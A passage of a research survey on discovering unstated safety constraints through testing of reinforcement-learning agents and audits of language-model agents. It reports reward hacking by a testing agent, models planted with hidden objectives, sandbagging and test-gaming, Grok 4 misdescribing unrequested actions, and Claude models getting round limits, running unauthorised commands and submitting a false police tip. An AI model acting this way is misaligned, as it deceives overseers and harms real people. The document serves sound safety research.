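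The 3,752 cases in MountainCar fall into three patterns. The agent loses one point per step, so reaching the hilltop one step late is enough to count as a case. The Acrobot challenger was slightly worse than the tested agent on average but still beat it from thousands of starting states. When He and colleagues added random wind to the Hopper task and required a statistically significant advantage over five runs, the number of cases fell to 88. Some of that drop must come from running each agent five times within the same two hours, but it suggests that many of the original differences were small.

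The results still helped to repair the tested agent. Further training on the episodes where the challenger had done better raised the agent's reward in every task and removed 74% to 100% of the safety failures already found. In these tasks, falling over usually ends the episode and stops the reward, so an agent that learns to earn more reward also gets better at staying upright.

That link is missing when the reward leaves out a constraint. DELTA's verdict depends on two numbers, both computed from R, so if two episodes earn the same reward and differ only in whether they break the missing constraint, DELTA treats them the same. Suppose the tested agent in the box world wedges the box and earns 45, while the challenger takes the detour and earns 43. DELTA reports no fault. If instead the tested agent takes the detour and the challenger wedges the box, DELTA reports a two-point fault in the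 tested agent. The repair step would then train the tested agent on the challenger's episodes, teaching it to wedge the box.

He and colleagues treat the reward as the reference for testing and regard its design as a separate problem. As they point out, a developer with a new concern can build it into the reward and run DELTA again, but only after the constraint has been discovered.

Comparing the agents' routes could be more useful than comparing their scores. DELTA already calculates how many of the regions on the tested agent's route are also on the challenger's, and uses this to guide its search. A reviewer could look at cases where the two agents earn almost the same reward by very different routes, as they do in the box world, and judge whether one route is objectionable. This would work only if the recorded episodes included different behaviour for the challenger to learn from. If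 the tested agent pushed the box down in every episode, a challenger restricted to similar actions would do so too.

### Asking people about behaviour that has not happened

Human reviewers can object to an episode for reasons that nobody wrote down, but usually only after it has happened. If a real robot has driven into a ditch, the objection comes too late to prevent it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed showing people invented episodes instead. Its method, ReQueST, has three steps.

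The first is to learn how the world works. The program collects episodes, here by taking random actions, and trains a model that predicts which starting states are likely and what each action will lead to. The model can then generate episodes that never took place and estimate how realistic they are.

In the second step, the program composes episodes for a person to judge. It looks for the episode τ that maximises

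J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how informative the person's answer should be, p is the episode's probability according to the learned model, and λ sets how much realism matters. The person labels each moment as good, neutral or unsafe, and the program trains a set of neural networks to predict those labels. It repeats the process until the person is satisfied with the predictions. There are four versions of J, and each produces a different kind of query:

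- episodes on which the networks disagree most, where an answer is likely to change the predictions;
- episodes that the networks rate most highly, which expose behaviour that would exploit errors in the learned reward;
- episodes that they rate lowest, which add examples of danger and let the person check that the networks have the right idea of it;
- episodes that differ most from those already labelled.

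In the last step, an agent plans its actions using the model of the world and the learned reward. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) illustrates the benefit with a simple navigation task. During training, the agent starts in the bottom left of a square, close to its goal and far from a trap in the top right. In the test, it starts in the top right. Methods that collect feedback only on episodes the agent has experienced never learn about the trap, because the agent finds the goal at once and has no reason to go further. ReQueST can collect feedback on any position, so it learned to recognise every unsafe state. Its agent never entered the trap, whereas agents trained by the other methods failed 75% of the time.

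The "people" in these experiments were programs that already had the correct reward function, so the rule about the trap was available to the judge but not to the agent. The situations the method can invent also depend on its model of the world. In the navigation task, where a state is a pair of coordinates, the best results came from ignoring realism (λ = 0). In a car-racing game with images, the best results came from allowing only episodes that were possible under the model. In a third experiment, on handwritten digits, ReQueST generated queries about digits that were absent from the training task, but Reddy and colleagues had trained the image generator on all ten. A generator trained only on grass and dirt would be unlikely to produce lava for Alice to judge.

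Three years later Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried the method with paid contractors. The agent moved around a three-dimensional arena eating apples. In one version it could fall off the edge, and in the other it had to avoid touching two red blocks because the distance between them determined its reward signal. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arenas to provide data for the world model. The judgments took another ten hours. A contractor watched short invented clips and drew a curve for each to show how good or bad every moment was.

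In the version with the edge, the resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer falls than an agent trained in the standard way. Most of the remaining falls were by the contractors during the exploration stage. So real people's feedback on invented behaviour can be good enough to train on.

The contractors did not have to discover the constraints, because their instructions told them to draw negative values near the edge or a red block. Uninstructed viewers would probably object to a fall, but they would have no reason to object to the agent touching a red block, since the harm depends on what the block does, which the video does not show. Human review can reveal constraints that viewers would recognise from the episode and general experience. It is much less likely to reveal one that depends on hidden facts about the system, unless some reviewers know those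 facts.

### Models as judges

Human judgment is also slow. In the study by Rahtz and colleagues, each curve covered 50 steps, or a little under a second of play, and took about 90 seconds to draw. At that rate, an hour of play would take about 108 hours. Testers therefore have a strong incentive to have a language or vision model judge episodes instead.

In a small demonstration, Gross and colleagues used GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, to describe the type of failure from the final image of a failed landing, in this case a spacecraft that had come down to the left of the pad. They suggest that this could help sort large numbers of failures, but they did not measure how often the descriptions were right. A judge that sees only the final image could also notice a box stuck in a corner, but not that a robot arm had struck someone on its way to the apple.

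Better evidence comes from the programming records that Deshpande and colleagues used to test models as reviewers. Even the best model they tried, which has since been superseded, scored poorly on single records, which is a reason not to trust one verdict on one episode. Those tests covered exploits that people had already identified and labelled. Accuracy is harder to measure for violations of rules that nobody has formulated, because a benchmark needs correct answers to compare verdicts against.

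Valle and colleagues point out that a language model asked to write the pass/fail check for a robot's task may invent details, and that its instructions may be ambiguous. They let three models suggest improvements to their list of failure types but made every decision themselves.

The argument for using a model as a judge is that it may object to something no engineer on the team had considered, since its training text describes many things that people mind. But the model may not apply what it knows. The two models that Gallego tested in the box world usually wedged the box when the prompt mentioned only efficiency. A judge asked whether the agent reached its target efficiently may well overlook the same problem. Asking what the owner of the room might object to gives it a better chance of noticing, but also produces more false alarms for a person to sort through.

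## Searching for behaviour worth judging

A person or a model can judge only a small share of the episodes that a policy could produce, so testers usually use a search program to choose which ones to generate. The program picks a starting situation, such as the angle of a pole or the positions of cars on a road, and runs the policy from there. Most programs then use the result to pick the next situation. Researchers built nearly all of these programs to find crashes. A tester who is looking for a missing rule can reuse them, but has to change what they search for.

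### Random and mutated starts

The simplest method is to draw starting situations at random. If a share *p* of them leads to failure, finding the first failure takes 1/*p* tests on average. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a pole-balancing policy that failed 226 of 100,000 random tests, so finding a failure should take about 442 tests on average. Over 20 repeated searches, it took an average of 491.5. Random sampling needs no information about the policy or its reward, but it doesn't use the results of earlier tests to choose later ones.

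Fuzzing, a long-established technique for testing ordinary software, does reuse earlier results. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, adapted it to policies:

1. Run the policy from a set of starting states, called seeds, and record the rewards and the states visited.
2. Pick a seed, favouring those where a small change to the start has a large effect.
3. Change the seed slightly, check that the new start is realistic, and run the policy from it.
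4. Record any crash. Keep the new start as a seed if it lowered the reward or led through an unfamiliar sequence of states, then go back to step 2.

MDPFuzz measures how familiar a sequence of states is by fitting a Gaussian mixture model, a statistical summary of the states seen so far. It treats a sequence as new if the model assigns it a low probability. MDPFuzz changes only the initial state of an episode, because altering a state partway through could, for example, make a car jump across the road.

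Pang and colleagues also tested whether isolated odd decisions matter. They took 10-second drives of 100 frames each and forced a driving policy to steer hard left or right in randomly chosen frames. Doing this in one frame never caused a collision in 1,000 runs, and doing it in half the frames caused a collision in only 11.5% of runs. They concluded that testers should look for severe outcomes, such as collisions, rather than momentary inconsistencies.

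The freshness measure can be very slow. For a simulated humanoid robot with 47 starting values, Lin and colleagues found that it took about 553 seconds per test case. Preparing 2,000 seeds would have taken more than 12 days, so they switched it off. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the method, but later researchers summarise the replication's findings differently. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) cites it as showing that simpler heuristics often do better, while Lin and colleagues cite it as showing that the measure is effective but time-consuming.

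*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) presents CureFuzz, which measures novelty with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and CureFuzz trains the other to predict the first one's output on states it has already encountered. The predictions are worse for unfamiliar states, so a larger error indicates a newer state. CureFuzz favours seeds that combine novelty with low reward, because novelty alone could produce many varied but harmless episodes.

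### Recombining episodes

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) search over whole episodes in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their program, STARLA, is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of candidate episodes, combines and alters them, and carries the most promising into the next generation. The first generation comes from random runs of the policy.

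STARLA considers an episode promising if it has a low total reward, a high estimated probability of containing a fault, or low certainty. The probability comes from a classifier trained on episodes already labelled faulty or not. Certainty is the average gap between the probabilities of the policy's chosen action and its second choice.

To combine two episodes, STARLA cuts both at a point where they pass through similar states and swaps the remainders. Similarity depends on Q(s, a), the total reward the policy expects after taking action *a* in state *s*. Two states match if

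⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉ for every action *a*

where the brackets mean rounding up and *d* sets how coarse the comparison is. STARLA also alters single states, for example by shifting the pole's angle slightly, and runs the policy from there. Since a spliced episode might never happen in practice, the program finally replays the best candidates and discards those that the policy does not follow. The replay is lenient. If the policy chooses a different action from the one in the candidate episode, STARLA shows it the state from that episode instead and checks again.

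In the pole-balancing task, STARLA found an average of 2,367 faulty episodes out of 5,441 executed, compared with 1,789 for random testing. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, it found an average of 466 out of 2,948, compared with 390 for random testing. These comparisons leave out the first generation. When Zolfagharian and colleagues included the episodes executed for it and the faults found in it, STARLA's advantage over random testing fell from 32% to 25% in the first task and from 19% to 11% in the second.

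Zolfagharian and colleagues warn that an episode can contain a safety fault and still earn a high reward. For instance, a driverless car that ignores stop signs may arrive sooner. MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and the first of STARLA's measures all guide the search towards low reward, which helps to find crashes that reduce the reward. But it also leads the search away from degenerate behaviour. In the box world, it would favour the harmless detour. STARLA's classifier could correct for this only if somebody had already labelled wedged boxes as faults.

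### Keeping one example of each behaviour

Finding a thousand starts that lead to much the same car crash teaches developers little, as Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*. They propose using quality-diversity search, which roboticists developed to find many different ways of doing a task well. The tester first chooses a behaviour descriptor, a few numbers that summarise how the policy acted in an episode. In the most common version, a grid divides the possible descriptors into cells, and an archive keeps at most one test case per cell. The search then repeats four steps:

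1. Select some test cases from the archive, or random ones at the beginning.
2. Alter or combine them to make new test cases.
3. Run the policy on each new case and record the descriptor, the total reward and whether the policy failed.
4. Add the case to the archive if its cell is empty or if it earned less reward than the case already there.

If b(x) is the descriptor of the episode that starts from *x*, and f(x) is its total reward, the search looks for the following in each cell *b*:

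the *x* that minimises f(x), subject to b(x) = b

At the end, the tester picks out the archived cases where the policy failed. A related method, novelty search, ignores reward and looks only for new behaviour.

With two changes, this design suits the search for a missing rule better than fuzzing does. The tester should look at the whole archive, not just the failures, because an episode that breaks an unwritten rule counts as a pass. The tester should also reverse the competition and keep the episode with the highest reward in each cell, because high-reward episodes are the most likely to contain degenerate behaviour.

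Suppose a search in the box world varies the box's starting position, and the descriptor records the box's final position. A reviewer would then see one episode for each final position the search found, and could notice that the box was stuck in a corner in some of them. If the descriptor recorded only the agent's final position, every successful episode would fall into the same cell, and the reviewer would see only one of them.

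### Predicting a test before running it

A single run in a realistic simulator can take tens of seconds, so some testers train a surrogate, a model that predicts a test's outcome, and use the simulator only for the most suspicious cases. Earlier surrogates predicted pass or fail directly from the starting situation. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) predicts the whole episode, using a model trained on step-by-step records from the policy's own training.

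Given a start, the DreamTest model predicts the policy's action, then how the situation will change, then the next action, and so on. For each step *t* it also estimates eₜ, the probability that the episode ends there, and yₜ, a score between 0 and 1 for how likely such an ending is to be a failure. Because the predictions involve chance, the program generates K versions of the episode and averages their scores:

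s = (1/K) Σₖ Σₜ eₖ,ₜ yₖ,ₜ

Xu and colleagues tested policies for parking a car, keeping a humanoid upright and driving round a track using camera images. Each method could propose 50 tests. Using ten DreamTest models together and the best search method for each task, they found an average of 14.5 new failures in the parking task, 21.5 in the humanoid task and 12.2 in the driving task. The best competing surrogates found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, though the difference for the humanoid could be due to chance. Random testing found fewer than one in the parking and driving tasks and no more than four in the humanoid task.

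Their paper also identifies two problems in how earlier studies evaluated surrogates. One is that they used failure labels from training logs, which can be out of date because the policy kept changing after they were recorded. When Xu and colleagues reran logged cases with the finished policies, the label changed in 2.0% of parking cases, 7.9% of humanoid cases and 10.0% of driving cases. Failures were rare in parking, so even that small change lowered the failure rate from 2.6% to 1.4%.

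The other problem is that a search starting from known failures may return those same failures. In one driving experiment, an average of 36.8 of the 50 proposed tests failed, but 33.0 of those were exact copies of failures in the log. Xu and colleagues suggest that DreamTest was accurate enough to keep the search inside a dense cluster of known failures, while less accurate surrogates let the search leave it. They therefore count only failures from new starting situations.

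When a rule is missing, the labels are wrong in a more basic way, because the log records every breach of that rule as a pass. A surrogate trained on those labels will steer the search away from the breaches. DreamTest's predictions of states and actions could still be useful. Once somebody had written the rule, a tester could relabel the logged episodes and retrain the part of the model that predicts failure.

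### Six methods compared

Kang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these search methods. They tested random sampling, an updated MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and a quality-diversity method they call QDFuzz. They also included SeqDivFuzz, which stops a test early if its states resemble those of previous tests, and G-Model, which uses a diffusion model to generate unusual starting situations. Each method ran five times in each of three environments, for 12 hours per run.

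In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and the policy fails if this takes more than 200 steps. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot fails if it falls within 300 steps. In CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, a car fails if it collides or does not reach its destination within 200 steps. Kang and colleagues call all of these failures crashes.

To exclude starts from which no policy could succeed, the researchers counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded from the same start. In random tests, these second policies never failed in the first two environments and failed 2.5% of the time in CARLA. The check also discards real faults that both policies share, which could include breaches of an undiscovered constraint.

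Two crashes counted as different if they differed in either the starting situation or the path the policy took. To measure variety, Kang and colleagues also clustered the crashes, once by starting situation and once by path. The table gives averages over the five runs, using the clusters by path.

| Method | MountainCar crashes | BipedalWalker crashes | BipedalWalker clusters | CARLA crashes | CARLA clusters |
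|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,731 | 8,026 | 15.8 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 13.0 | 291 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 140 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 2.0 | 188 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 2.0 | 77 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 16.4 | 195 | 4.2 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in every environment, and random testing came second in the two simpler ones. Speed explains much of this. In BipedalWalker, random testing ran 444,764 tests and SeqDivFuzz only 7,413. QDFuzz had the highest share of tests that ended in a crash, at 5.56%, compared with 3.32% for MDPFuzz and 1.81% for random testing, so it would have come first if testing had been limited by number of tests instead of hours. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discarded seeds so quickly that they ran out before the 12 hours were up in both simpler environments. CureFuzz found exactly 1,000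 crashes in every BipedalWalker run, the same as the number of seeds it started with, so it may have been dropping each seed after one crash.

The ranking by variety is different. MDPFuzz's 291 crashes in CARLA fell into 2.0 clusters, while random testing's 157 fell into 6.2. Two is the lowest cluster count in the results, and probably the lowest that the clustering method can return. The crash counts in CARLA varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 55% of the average for MDPFuzz and 68% for QDFuzz, but MDPFuzz produced two clusters every time.

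Varied starts did not guarantee varied behaviour. In BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz's crashes covered 8.0 clusters when grouped by starting situation, the most of any method, but only 2.0 when grouped by path. The paper's discussion mistakenly describes the 8.0 as a measure of behaviour. In MountainCar, every method's crashes covered 2.0 clusters when grouped by path.

The methods had almost no crash-causing starts in common. Kang and colleagues conclude that each explores a different region and recommend combining them. The advice is sensible, but the methods may have found similar behaviour from different starts, because many starts can lead to the same kind of fall. Kang and colleagues also trained classifiers on BipedalWalker to recognise an approaching crash from its last 25 steps. A classifier trained on one method's crashes was at least 93% accurate on every other method's, which suggests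 that the crashes had much in common.

Kang and colleagues then retrained the walking policy on each method's crashes and repeated all six searches. SeqDivFuzz had supplied the fewest crashes, but retraining on them was the only repair that reduced the number found by every method, by between 2.0% and 79.5%. Retraining on QDFuzz's crashes, whose paths varied the most, increased the number MDPFuzz found by 30.7%. Neither the number of crashes nor the variety of their paths was a good guide to their value for repair.

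### When reward gives no direction

Lin and colleagues measured how many tests each method needed to find its first failure, and random testing did much better by this standard. In the pole-balancing task, it needed 491.5 tests on average, compared with 657.5 for G-Model, 1,616.5 for quality-diversity search, 2,182.6 for CureFuzz and 2,341.4 for MDPFuzz. It also needed fewer tests than all four in a moon-landing task. But in MountainCar, MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests, while random testing needed 2,177.

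The reward explains most of this. Every successful pole-balancing episode earns exactly 500 points, so the score doesn't show when a failure is close. In the moon-landing task, some successful episodes far from any failure earn low rewards and draw the search to the wrong place. In MountainCar, low-reward successes surround the failures, so the search can reach the failures by moving towards lower rewards. An undiscovered constraint is more like the pole-balancing case, since the reward has no term for it. A search guided by reward would come close to a violation only by luck, or because the violation happened to affect something the reward measures.

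Lin and colleagues' own method, Prior Random Testing, does not use reward. It starts with the situations a person would expect to be hardest and spreads later tests as evenly as possible. Suppose a starting value can range from 0 to 1 and the method has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test is at 1, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour, and the one after is at 0.5, which is 0.2 from its nearest neighbours. When there is more than one value to choose, the method fills such gaps one dimension at a time. Prior Random Testing needed 62.65 tests in the pole-balancing task and 70.15 in the moon-landing task, fewer than any other method, but in MountainCar it needed 444.3, many more than MDPFuzz.

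Difficulty is a good guide to where a policy will lose its balance or run out of time, but it is less useful for finding degenerate behaviour, which can appear in easy situations, as it does in the box world. The even spread would still help a tester who did not know where to look.

### A tester that gamed its own reward

Testers can also use reinforcement learning as the search method. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, trained an agent to control a simulated factory worker and make a mobile robot collide with him. The robot had a controller that predicted his movements and, in most tests, laser scanners that triggered an emergency stop if he came too close.

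At each step, the testing agent received between 100 and 200 points for a collision, or up to 1 point for being near the robot while it was moving. In many runs it learned to avoid collisions. The worker walked in front of the robot to trigger an emergency stop, stepped away so that the robot would restart, and repeated this until time ran out, earning a small reward on each approach. Huck and colleagues tried ending such episodes early, which only partly solved the problem. They then rewarded the agent only once, at the end of each episode, for its most dangerous moment. They saw no more reward hacking, and average running times fell by 19% to 61%.

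With this reward, the agent found more collisions than random movements did in 24 of 27 comparisons. Some of these collisions came from a real design flaw, a gap between the areas that the laser scanners covered. However, the agent's collisions were only slightly more varied than those from random movements. Huck and colleagues sorted the collisions into eight or nine types, depending on whether the robot had a scanner. Across nine combinations of starting position and scanner setting, the agent found more types than random movements did in four, fewer in one and the same number in the other four.

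The stop-and-start trick did not help find collisions, but it showed that one person could repeatedly hold up the robot, which might have interested the factory's owners. The researchers treated the trick as a fault in the tester because the study counted only collisions as failures. They may have been right, but anyone searching for missing rules should examine such behaviour before removing it.

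Chang, Vargas and colleagues had mixed results with a similar approach in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (2026). They trained a driver to make other cars crash while staying safe itself. On a road with several lanes, it caused an average of 154.75 failures in 1,000 attempts, compared with 117.75 for a method that repeatedly samples near its earlier successes. In a single-lane line of cars, it caused 103.75, compared with 527.75 for the sampling method. Both methods needed a logical formula, written in advance, to define a successful attack.

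### Variety before quantity

All of these studies defined failure before the search began. They measure how well a program finds violations of a known rule and give no direct evidence of how well it would help someone discover a new rule. The same is true of searches for boundary states, from which a wrong action leads to failure.

The definitions also differ between studies of the same task. In pole balancing, Lin and colleagues count a failure if the pole tips too far or the cart strays from the centre. Zolfagharian and colleagues count only the straying cart and treat a fallen pole as a normal ending. In the hill-climbing task, Kang and colleagues count a failure if the car is too slow, while Zolfagharian and colleagues count one if it goes over the left-hand edge. Two teams could run the same policy from the same starts and report different failures, and neither would report a problem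 outside its own definition. For example, a walking robot that dragged one leg would pass a test that counted only falls.

Thousands of similar crashes can be useful when the safety rule is known, for example to estimate a failure rate, but when it is unknown, somebody has to watch the episodes. At one minute each, MDPFuzz's 11,945 crashes in BipedalWalker would take 199 hours to review, while one from each of its 13 clusters would take 13 minutes. The reviewer is more likely to find a new reason to object in a different behaviour than in a second example of the same fall.

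The reviewer also needs to see successful episodes. About 97% of MDPFuzz's tests in BipedalWalker did not count as crashes, and any breach of an unwritten rule that left the robot standing would be among them. A tester could group all the episodes by behaviour and show the reviewer one or two from each group, beginning with those that earned the most reward. Random testing is a reasonable way to generate the episodes, since it takes little compute and the crashes it found in BipedalWalker were nearly as varied as those found by QDFuzz, which deliberately searches for variety.

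What the reviewer sees depends on how the tester describes behaviour. Xu and colleagues grouped driving failures by the car's distance from the centre of the road, and humanoid failures by the height of the torso. If a tester grouped successful episodes this way, a car that sped along the centre line could be grouped with one that drove slowly, and a humanoid that swung its arms dangerously with one that kept them still. The number of groups also matters, so Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis for every number from 2 to 40. A tester who does not know what the missing rule is about should group the episodes several times using different descriptions, including some that have little to do with the task, such as what the robot touched on its way.

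## Open-ended audits of language-model agents

A few numbers, such as torso height, can describe how a robot walks, and a search program can look for walks that differ in those numbers. No equally obvious set of numbers describes the behavior of a language-model agent, a program in which a language model writes messages, runs commands and uses websites to complete a task. Testers mostly learn how such an agent behaves by talking to it and reading records of its work.

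### Text as an action

A language-model agent trained by reinforcement learning is a policy in the same sense as a driving or walking policy. Its state is the text of the instructions, the conversation so far and any tool output. Its action is the next message or command, and an episode is the transcript of a whole task. The reward comes from a checker or grader that scores each transcript, so a rule missing from the score has the same effect as in the box world.

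Language-model agents have far more possible actions, though. The agent in the box world has four moves, so a patient designer could go through every arrangement of the board and mark each forbidden move. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, different messages of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but the rest are still too many for anyone to check. Developers therefore forbid kinds of action, and their list includes only the kinds they have thought of. Whether a message does harm also depends on where it goes. An invented sighting of a murder suspect is harmless in a short story but not in a police tip form.

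In an open-ended audit, the auditor looks for objectionable behaviour without knowing in advance what it is. In an ordinary safety evaluation, the evaluator chooses a behaviour, such as helping with a crime, and measures how often it happens. An open-ended audit should instead produce a description that others can check, for example that the model praises everything its users write. This makes it the nearest thing to a direct search for a missing rule. But if the auditor finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the auditor missed something.

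### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can remove that ambiguity by planting a flaw and scoring auditors on whether they find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to behave in whatever way it predicted automatic graders would score highly, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The successful teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helped, but in a later contest, conversation alone was again not enough, this time to identify models that deliberately did badly in tests.

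People cannot repeat such an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with a program. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. Some of these behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others depend on the situation. For example, one copy gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and treats everyone else normally.

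The researchers planted each behaviour by training a model either on 3,000 conversations that displayed it, mixed with ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents that described the model behaving that way. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit what it did. With 14 behaviours and two methods at each step, this produced 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It was told that each target had a planted behaviour, but not which one. It could talk to the target in every run, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It finished by listing ten guesses, and another model judged whether any was right. The table shows some of the results, with 16 runs for each combination of target and tools.

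| Investigator's tools | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Also has the target continue raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Also has the target write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Also fixes the first words of the target's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Also reads summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
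| Also adjusts the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best configurations, the helper model wrote many different prompts, ran them all and returned the answers together. Without the helper, the same three tools did no better than conversation, partly because the investigator used them poorly. It never tried the raw-text tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The honesty adjustment did harm, because targets often admitted to faults they did not have and the investigator followed the false leads.

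How the flaw got into the model mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and were later penalised in training for admitting to it. No tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points on these models.

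In some failures, the investigator saw the evidence but missed its significance. When one model could not solve a programming problem, it wrote code that just returned the answers the tests expected. A tool that reads the model's internal activity showed the investigator features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew steadily more excitable as a conversation went on. The investigator read summaries that described this directly but attributed it to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis about a model is easy compared with thinking of the right one.

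### Scenarios written by a model

Petri, the tool that supplied those summaries, automates most of an audit. Anthropic released it in October 2025 for anyone to use, and Anthropic has included it in the assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It works in four steps:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description in ordinary language of a situation to explore.
2. An auditor model acts out the situation. It plays the user, invents the results of any tools the target calls, and continues for many turns.
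3. A judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deceiving the user, and summarises it.
4. The researcher reads the transcripts that look worst, and often rewrites the seed.

Petri is more open-ended than a pass/fail check because a seed describes a situation and need not contain a rule. Its judge also rates how concerning and how bizarre a transcript is in general, and those ratings could pick out behaviour that fits no named category. Still, somebody has to think of the situation. The invented tools are another limit, because a simulated website contains only what the auditor model puts there. The method for querying people about invented episodes had the same problem with lava.

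Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seeds on each target with two auditor models, producing 362 transcripts per target, each scored by three judges. Of the models available that January, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored best. xAI's Grok 4 had a high score for deceiving users. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found a recurring pattern behind this score, in which the model took actions nobody had requested and then misdescribed them when the user asked.

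The scores allow comparisons between models but do not estimate how often a model misbehaves in use. As Anthropic points out, they depend on how many seeds give the model an opportunity to show a trait, and that number is largely arbitrary. For example, the researchers rewrote many seeds and added a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for revision, because some models behave differently when they detect a test. Several targets then scored lower for taking initiative of their own. After reading the transcripts, the researchers found that this was probably because the temptations now came later, among mundane details, and some models missed them, rather than because the models had become more cautious.

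*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an independent nonprofit took over Petri's development in May 2026, with a third version that lets researchers adjust the auditor and the target separately.

*Petri 2.0* gives no error rate for the judges. Using three judges reduces dependence on any one, but they may share blind spots. The closest thing to a miss rate comes from the tests with planted flaws, where access to Petri's summaries slightly lowered the investigator's success on average, though the effect varied widely between behaviours. With the summaries, the investigator's success at finding the model that defers to mistaken users rose from 17 of 64 runs to 41, while its success at finding the model that withholds information from people who might harm animals fell from 60 to 37.

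Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the losses to how the investigator used the summaries. With summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did without them, and in half of the runs with summaries it used its questions to test ideas borrowed from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. The experiment used the first version of Petri with its standard seeds, many of them about high-stakes sabotage, and a small model as the reader. A skilled team writing its own seeds would probably do better, but people who start from a tool's list of concerns can also neglect problems that aren't on it.

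### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes behaviours that nobody had planted. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and got round limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the known cases to be minimal.

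On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved murder. It submitted a message claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page gave no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields empty. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms.

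This is almost a pure example of an undiscovered constraint. The designers had tried to list what the model must not do on a stranger's website, the model did something that was not clearly on the list, and they objected as soon as they saw it. A false tip is arguably "destructive", which would mean that the rule existed but was too vague to settle the question. A ban on submitting any form would have prevented the tip, but it would also have ruled out many of the harmless tasks the model was meant to do. A better rule would probably restrict invented statements that reach real people.

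In most of the other cases, the model broke a rule that any designer could have stated beforehand. For example, Claude ran commands on a university's server. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions another incident, in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. That wording suggests the model had instructions to stop.

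Anthropic describes most of the behaviours as "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. Rewarding finished tasks but not well-judged decisions to stop could produce this behaviour, though the cases alone do not establish the cause. This explanation does not fit the police tip, which Anthropic treats separately as example content that the model apparently produced without meaning to mislead anyone.

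No alarm drew attention to the tip. The police website marked it as spam and never forwarded it. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted. Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all of the described cases in its tests. Those tests covered known examples, and the next unlisted action may look quite different.

Evaluations can also expose behaviour that they were not designed to measure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested how well Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations, which a score for hacking skill alone would not have shown.

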